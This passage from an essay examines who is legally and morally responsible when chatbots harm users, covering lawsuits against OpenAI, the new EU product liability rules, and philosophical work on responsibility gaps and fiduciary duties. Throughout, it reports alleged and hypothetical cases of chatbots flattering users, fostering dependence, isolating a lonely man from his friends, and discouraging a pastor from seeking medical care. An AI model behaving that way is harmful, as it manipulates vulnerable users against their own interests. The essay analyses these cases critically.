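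Pleading both is sensible, because most of the states' claims could succeed even if the flattery surprised OpenAI. Quartz (2026) lists Florida's ten counts by type:

| Type of claim | Counts | Main question | Must OpenAI have wanted the flattery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | 4 | Did it mislead consumers or treat them unfairly? | No, though willful violations can bring higher penalties |
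| Negligence | 2 | Did it take reasonable care? | No |
| Product liability | 2 | Was the product defective, or did it lack a warning? | No |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | Did it knowingly make a false statement? | No, but it must have known that the statement was false |
| Public nuisance | 1 | Did it unreasonably endanger the public? | Usually not |

Alleging deliberate design can support higher penalties, and jurors are likely to be angrier with a company that planned the harm than with one that overlooked it. But deliberate design is the hardest part of the states' case to prove with what is publicly known, so a state that relied on this allegation alone could lose even if the company had been careless.

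In September Florida also asked the court for a temporary injunction. It accused OpenAI of gross negligence and wrote that AI companies "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). This is a clever reply to a company that says it could not predict what training would produce, because that company is also admitting that it sold something it did not understand. On its own, though, the argument would apply to every large language model, since nobody fully understands any of them. It is stronger when the state can name a specific test that the company could have run but didn't, such as the sycophancy test missing from the April 2025 launch.

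Among other things, Florida wants the court to stop ChatGPT from offering further information once it has answered a question. A court could order this without deciding whether engineers asked for those offers or the model learned to make them.

OpenAI replied to the October suits that it has built safeguards for children and continues to improve them. Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* also reports the company's figure that teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average. We can learn little from this average about the users in the lawsuits, because if one teenager in a hundred spent four hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only 2.4 minutes to it.

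### The user's share of the fault

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in April 2025, was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by that March, according to his parents' complaint. They allege a defective design, missing warnings and negligence (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If that is right, it changes the argument about foreseeability, because OpenAI's systems had detected the danger to this user during the conversations, even though the company may not have expected training to produce the chatbot's replies. The parents could then blame OpenAI for failing to act on its own warnings, whatever caused those replies.

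OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blaming his misuse of it. The company cited its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. It also said the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Section 1714.46 does not prevent this defence, because the defence concerns a person's conduct.

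Other private suits make different claims about OpenAI's intent. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence. The *Winters Complaint* (2026), also from Tech Justice Law, has less to prove because it alleges that OpenAI "knew, or should have known" of the risks to vulnerable users. It blames a race for market share and seeks to hold unnamed employees and investors responsible for cutting safety tests short before GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

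Scott Winters, a pastor, had asked ChatGPT about his health for months. According to the complaint, the chatbot at first advised him to see a doctor, but did so less often as the conversations grew longer. In the summer of 2025 it allegedly encouraged him to stay in his recliner and avoid moving. On 13 July he nearly died of blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused.

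Relatives had urged Winters to get medical care, and a jury could treat his failure to listen as partly his own fault and reduce his compensation. But his lawyers allege that the chatbot had isolated him from those relatives and convinced him that seeking care might even be lethal. If they can prove this, the manipulation caused his refusal, and reducing his compensation for it would mean that the better a chatbot manipulates people, the less its maker pays. A smaller deduction might still be fair if Winters had ignored clear warnings before he came to depend on the chatbot. The dated transcripts should help a jury separate the periods before and after he became dependent.

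Winters and the Raines sued in California, where a coordinated proceeding now combines claims by ChatGPT users and their families. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could sue the company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and treated its app as a product for some of her claims. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others before trial, so those suits won't show how a jury would divide the fault. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that the company had put profits ahead of children's safety.

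### The European rule for software that changes

From 9 December 2026, intent and carelessness will matter much less in the European Union. Its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took all reasonable care, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Harm includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so the lonely man could claim for diagnosed depression but not for the loss of his friends alone.

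The directive applies to products put on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones. A chatbot already on sale can come under the new rules if an update or its own continuous learning changes it substantially.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. That suited products like toasters, which manufacturers rarely change after selling them. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on servers it controls and can replace the model at any time, so it could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot was harmless when the user signed up. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive's preamble adds that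 a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

| Company's argument | California | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acted by itself. | Not allowed | No defence |
| We did not want this behaviour. | No answer to negligence, but useful against punitive damages | Irrelevant |
| Nobody could have foreseen it. | Allowed | Works only if existing scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect |
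| The fault appeared after launch. | May affect causation or foreseeability | No defence if the software was under the manufacturer's control |
| The user was also at fault. | Can reduce compensation | Can reduce or remove compensation |

Under the rule in the third row, European companies keep only a narrow version of the defence of surprise, and individual countries may remove even that. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't use it just because its own engineers had never read about sycophancy. Published tests for sycophancy make the defence hard to use for plain flattery. It might still work for a case like the simulated chatbot that harmed only the users who liked red, if no known test would have found the pattern.

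The directive also helps when records are missing, because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that the claim is probably right, so a user would not need to rerun the training to win. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, as Nguyen and colleagues note in support of their own proposal.

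A company's best remaining argument may be that a chatbot's reply is not a product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and a company could say that bad advice about friends or medicine is only information. The user would answer that a chatbot, unlike an e-book, writes its advice for one person, and that the defect is in the software that writes it. European courts have not yet decided the question.

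## Who is morally responsible for harm the company did not want

Under the new European rules, a company can owe compensation for harm it took every reasonable care to avoid, but owing compensation is not enough to make it blameworthy. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. If a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles, she causes her colleagues' deaths, but we would not normally condemn her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is morally responsible, which means other people may rightly blame or punish her.

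The invented subscription company falls between these cases. It did not want the lonely man to lose his friends, but it chose the training that taught the chatbot to talk him out of seeing them. We cannot use causal shares to decide how much blame it deserves, because a malicious company and a careless one could have the same shares.

### The company made every choice

The simplest answer is that the company is to blame for everything its chatbot does, since its people chose the goal and the reward signal and decided to launch it. The chatbot cannot share the blame. According to the handbook chapter, it makes no sense to hold something responsible if blame cannot affect it physically or mentally, and blame cannot affect current AI systems in either way.

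But this answer treats careful and careless companies alike. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. A healthy patient who gets a false diagnosis may suffer badly, and the designers' choice helped to cause this, but no perfect system was available. A chatbot company could also make sensible choices, test them thoroughly and still hurt somebody. Blaming it as severely as a company that never tested anything would ignore the care it took.

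A blameless company may still have to explain what happened, compensate the user and fix the chatbot. It has the records, can change the model, and earned money from taking the risk. These are good reasons to make it answer for the harm, though they don't justify resenting it.

### What the company could foresee and prevent

It seems fairer for blame to depend on what the company could have foreseen and prevented. The first time a training method does an unexpected kind of harm, the company may deserve little blame. If it uses the same method again without changing anything, it deserves much more. OpenAI was no longer in the first situation in April 2025, because its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the launch.

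As in court, the company can be responsible without having foreseen the exact reply. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers an oil company executive whose drilling team skips a safety procedure. The executive may not have known that this team would skip it, but should have known that such mistakes were likely when the company strongly rewarded finishing quickly. Similarly, managers who reward thumbs-up ratings can be expected to know that people like flattery, even if they can't predict what a chatbot will tell a particular user.

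Managers may say they had no choice but to launch. Thompson compares officials who say this with Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for choosing between the two, though not for the storm. The managers usually had alternatives too, such as delaying for a month or launching a less popular model, and we can ask whether these were worse than the risk to users.

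Tying blame to foresight seems to reward ignorance, because a company can then reduce its blame by not running tests. The usual reply to this objection is that people are also responsible for what they should have known. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers have a duty to learn it. This reply works well for known dangers, but it is harder to say how far a company must go in looking for dangers that nobody has yet described.

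### Does learning leave a responsibility gap?

Matthias argues that nobody deserves the blame for what some learning machines do. We hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what they do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by providing a manual that describes how the machine will behave. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

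A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors, so an error need not mean that anyone designed the machine badly. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", in which no person had enough control to deserve the blame.

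Like the robot dog, a chatbot that learns to flatter finds a way to score well that its makers did not have in mind. But there are several good replies to Matthias.

We often blame people for events they could not control. The handbook chapter's example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but knew about the risk and chose to drive. In the same way, we can blame a company for releasing a chatbot even if the company could not control a particular reply.

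Matthias would object that the company has only statistical knowledge. Knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't tell us what a particular lift will do, so Matthias considers such figures no help in assigning responsibility. Such figures matter more for a product with millions of users. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing serious harm in any conversation and holds 100 million conversations a day. The company should expect about ten serious cases every day. It doesn't know who will be hurt, just as the driver didn't know when the seizure would come.

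Unlike the lift's maker, a chatbot company can also usually train a model, stop, test it and then release a version that no longer changes. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot became harmful over several rounds of training, and a company could have examined it after each one. Matthias's argument applies better to systems that keep learning while people use them, though a company can switch those off too.

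Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but treats this as a separate issue. It is the main issue with chatbots, because we mostly blame the company for deciding to train and sell the chatbot in a certain way, and people made that decision.

A real gap in responsibility can still arise when nobody could have foreseen the harm, as the handbook chapter accepts. A company whose careful tests missed a strange pattern, such as harm only to users who like red, might deserve no blame the first time. The chapter adds that such a gap need not be a moral disaster, because engineers can correct a fault without anyone being punished, and we can honour a victim in other ways, such as with a funeral. The point about engineers is less convincing for a business, which may not correct a fault that brings people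 back every day unless it faces the prospect of blame.

The chapter is also less helpful on whom to blame. It assigns blame mainly to the people who use a machine, such as a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, because they know the risks and accept them. But when a chatbot manipulates its user, the user is the victim. The lonely man knew he was talking to a machine but not what its training had rewarded.

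### Many people and no decision to harm

Even if the company is to blame, it may be hard to find anyone inside it who is. In the invented company, a manager sets the target of three visits a week, an engineer builds the reward model from thumbs-up ratings, an analyst reports that the new version won its A/B test, and an executive approves the launch, but none of them decides to keep anyone away from his friends.

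In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Several people may be responsible, but we can't easily tell who they are or how much blame each deserves. In Matthias's gap, by contrast, nobody is responsible. The handbook chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable.

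Thompson rejects the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He would ask whether each person's actions contributed to the harm and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. It is no excuse that a colleague would have done the same thing, because if that excused one person it would excuse the colleague too, and eventually everyone.

It also helps to describe the failure narrowly. Even if we never find the person responsible for "harm to lonely users", we can probably find the person who decided the launch did not need a test for it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise think it is hasty to conclude that individual responsibility must disappear when people act together.

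Even so, Thompson accepts that the individual faults may be far smaller than the harm. An analyst who fails to read enough transcripts makes a modest mistake, even if someone dies partly as a result. Thompson therefore also asks who could have changed how the organisation worked. At OpenAI in April 2025, that would be whoever knew that the launch process left out the company's research on emotional reliance and had the authority to change this.

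Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee an organisation's structure, so that we know whom to blame if they leave a defect in place. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict, because people learn a lot about an organisation from friends inside it. To judge a chatbot's launch, for example, an overseer would need to have seen the company's A/B tests without having a bonus that depended on daily users.

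### What a company owes people who rely on it

We can also ask what the company owed the user before anything went wrong. Lange's paper of August 2026 argues that developers of AI assistants can be fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act in another person's interest, and that person reasonably relies on them. Lange thinks a developer can undertake this without a contract, by building an assistant that seems attentive to users' interests and invites them to depend on it. Companion and adviser chatbots are the clearest cases, but a general chatbot can qualify if someone uses it for months and trusts it with personal details.

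A fiduciary has four duties, and the invented company could breach each of them:

| Duty | What it requires | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not putting the company's interests above the user's | Choosing a training signal because it raises renewals, at the user's expense |
| Care | Making competent, informed decisions and looking for harm | Never checking what the thumbs-up ratings taught the model |
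| Candour | Telling users what they need to know to protect themselves | Letting the chatbot promise lasting friendship that the company won't guarantee |
| Good faith | Using its power over the product only for purposes users could reasonably expect | Changing the chatbot's character to suit the managers' own idea of a good life |

A duty of loyalty fits the company-level gap because both concern a conflict between what the company wants and what is good for the user. Lange sees no conflict when a company trains on a signal that tracks benefit to users. The conflict is clearest when the company trains on retention or revenue. Under a duty of loyalty, the company may make a profit, but not by sacrificing the user's interest.

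A duty of care fits the training-level gap because it requires the company to find out whether its training produced what it wanted. A user reading one reply at a time can hardly notice a change over several months, but the company can see it in the records of many users. Lange argues that a developer who could detect such a pattern and doesn't look is in breach of this duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. On this view, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant. It also can't design a system so that it is unable to see the harm and then cite privacy as an excuse, unless privacy was the real reason for the design.

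The fit is not exact, because a failure of care becomes a failure of loyalty when the company knowingly keeps a misleading score for the sake of engagement.

A company can breach these duties without hurting anybody. A trustee who puts a client's money into a business she profits from is at fault even if the investment does well, because the client was entitled to a judgment free of that conflict. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could wrong the lonely man even if he ignored the chatbot's advice and rang his friends. We can therefore criticise a company before anyone is hurt, although most of us would still think it worse if he had lost his friends.

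Lange argues that a developer can breach the duty of good faith even when it acts for users' own good. In Lange's example, the developer makes its assistant disagree with users more often and announces the change beforehand. Engagement is likely to fall, so the motive is not selfish, but Lange still considers the change a breach because the users did not authorise the developer to decide how they should use the assistant. That seems too strict if the old version had manipulated them, because their wish to keep it may be part of the harm. Lange does allow changes made for genuine safety reasons, such as a legal duty to protect vulnerable users, and suggests offering a choice of settings where possible.

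Lange builds on a category of misalignment from Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle* (2025), in which an AI system serves its developer at the user's expense. Gabriel and Keeling think AI's principles should come from a fair process that developers could justify to the people affected, and that following human intentions or being helpful, honest and harmless is not enough. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* counts a system as misaligned in this way only if it favours the developer disproportionately, so a company may still charge for a useful chatbot. The category covers a manipulative chatbot that benefits its developer, whether managers planned the manipulation or training produced it. We need something like Lange's duties to identify what the company itself did wrong in each case.

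The legal scholars Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that fiduciary duties to users could control large internet companies. They were responding to the law professor Jack Balkin, who had proposed these duties for companies like Facebook. In *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, they point out that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from what is bad for users. They could not see how users would win that conflict while Facebook made its money from targeted advertising. They also feared that talk of loyalty would distract lawmakers from the company's business model and market power.

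Some of their objections are weaker for chatbots. They argued that Facebook gives people access to a network, not individual advice as doctors and lawyers do, but a chatbot does give individual advice. Chatbot subscribers also pay for the service, unlike Facebook's users. But the conflict with shareholders remains, because a subscription company can profit from users' dependence.

Lange responds by limiting the duties to assistants that people come to rely on, and by offering them alongside regulation. Under these duties, a company must remove a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must shield its decisions from the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the training. If that fails too, it must stop the activity. But Lange concedes that it is hard, with current methods, to separate engagement from what commercial chatbots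 learn to optimise. If they can't be separated, a loyal company would have to give up this way of training, which would bring Lange close to Khan and Pozen's view that the business itself has to change.

### How people judge users, developers and AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five experiments on whom people blame when an AI does harm. In the first, 50 participants read about an AI that decided by itself to hack into bank accounts after a user asked it to "generate money quickly". On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In the second, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. People seem to put the most blame on whoever chose the harmful method.

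Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less, unlike the mock jurors in the other study, who had to divide 100% of the fault.

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but it released the system anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, it had not tested the system properly. Participants judged the two developers similarly, with average blame of about 78 for ignoring the results and 82 for failing to test, even though they thought the first developer was better able to foresee the harm (81 points versus 62). Adding a developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

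This result may not count against the view that blame rises with foresight, because the two stories also had different users. The user was a criminal who had ordered the hacking in the story where the developer ignored its tests, but had only asked for money and gone shopping in the one where it failed to test. Participants may have directed at the criminal some of the anger they would otherwise have felt towards the developer that ignored its tests. With about 80 people reading each story, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. None of the stories involved a chatbot that manipulated its own user.

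Carro and Lagnado call their work descriptive. It can help predict how jurors will react to a company that says it didn't know, and it gives philosophers an intuition to explain. It can't show that the intuition is right, since most people in a society can share a moral mistake. One reason to blame the two developers equally is that a company could otherwise reduce its blame by not testing. But a developer that has seen the danger and goes ahead knowingly risks other people's safety, while one that failed to test may only have been disorganised. Equal blame therefore seems right when a company avoided testing in order not to know, but otherwise ignoring bad results is worse.

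### Does it help that the company wanted only moderate engagement?

The invented company's managers had a modest goal, which lessens their blame in one respect. They did not set out to isolate the man, so we can't accuse them of malice. Managers who had wanted him friendless would be much worse, even if their chatbot sent him the same reply.

The managers' wish to protect friendships excuses them much less for what they failed to do. It could have helped the man only by affecting the training or the launch, and they applied it to neither. It even counts against them a little, because managers who worry about news stories on addiction can't say that the danger never occurred to them. A competitor might want people to visit every day but test each new version on simulated lonely users and withdraw any that discourages them from seeing friends. Its goal may be further from its users' interest,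 but if a harmful reply slipped through, it would deserve less blame for that reply than the company with the modest goal and no tests.

The managers' reasons matter too. They wanted moderate use partly to save money, so if heavy users became cheap to serve, they might well want seven visits a week. Their limit would count for more if they had chosen it for subscribers' good and if they would lower it for someone better off visiting once a week.

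Blame within the company depends on who neglected the limit. If the managers told the engineers to protect friendships and the engineers ignored the instruction, the engineers deserve more of the blame. If the managers mentioned the limit only in a strategy document and gave nobody the job of checking that it was followed, the managers deserve most of it.

The managers' good intentions matter most at the first launch. Suppose that three months later, the company's figures show that some subscribers now visit every day and write mostly about having nobody else to talk to. If the managers wanted moderate engagement, they would treat this as a failure and find out what the chatbot had been telling these people. If they instead reported it to investors as growth, they could no longer defend themselves by saying they had wanted only three visits a week.
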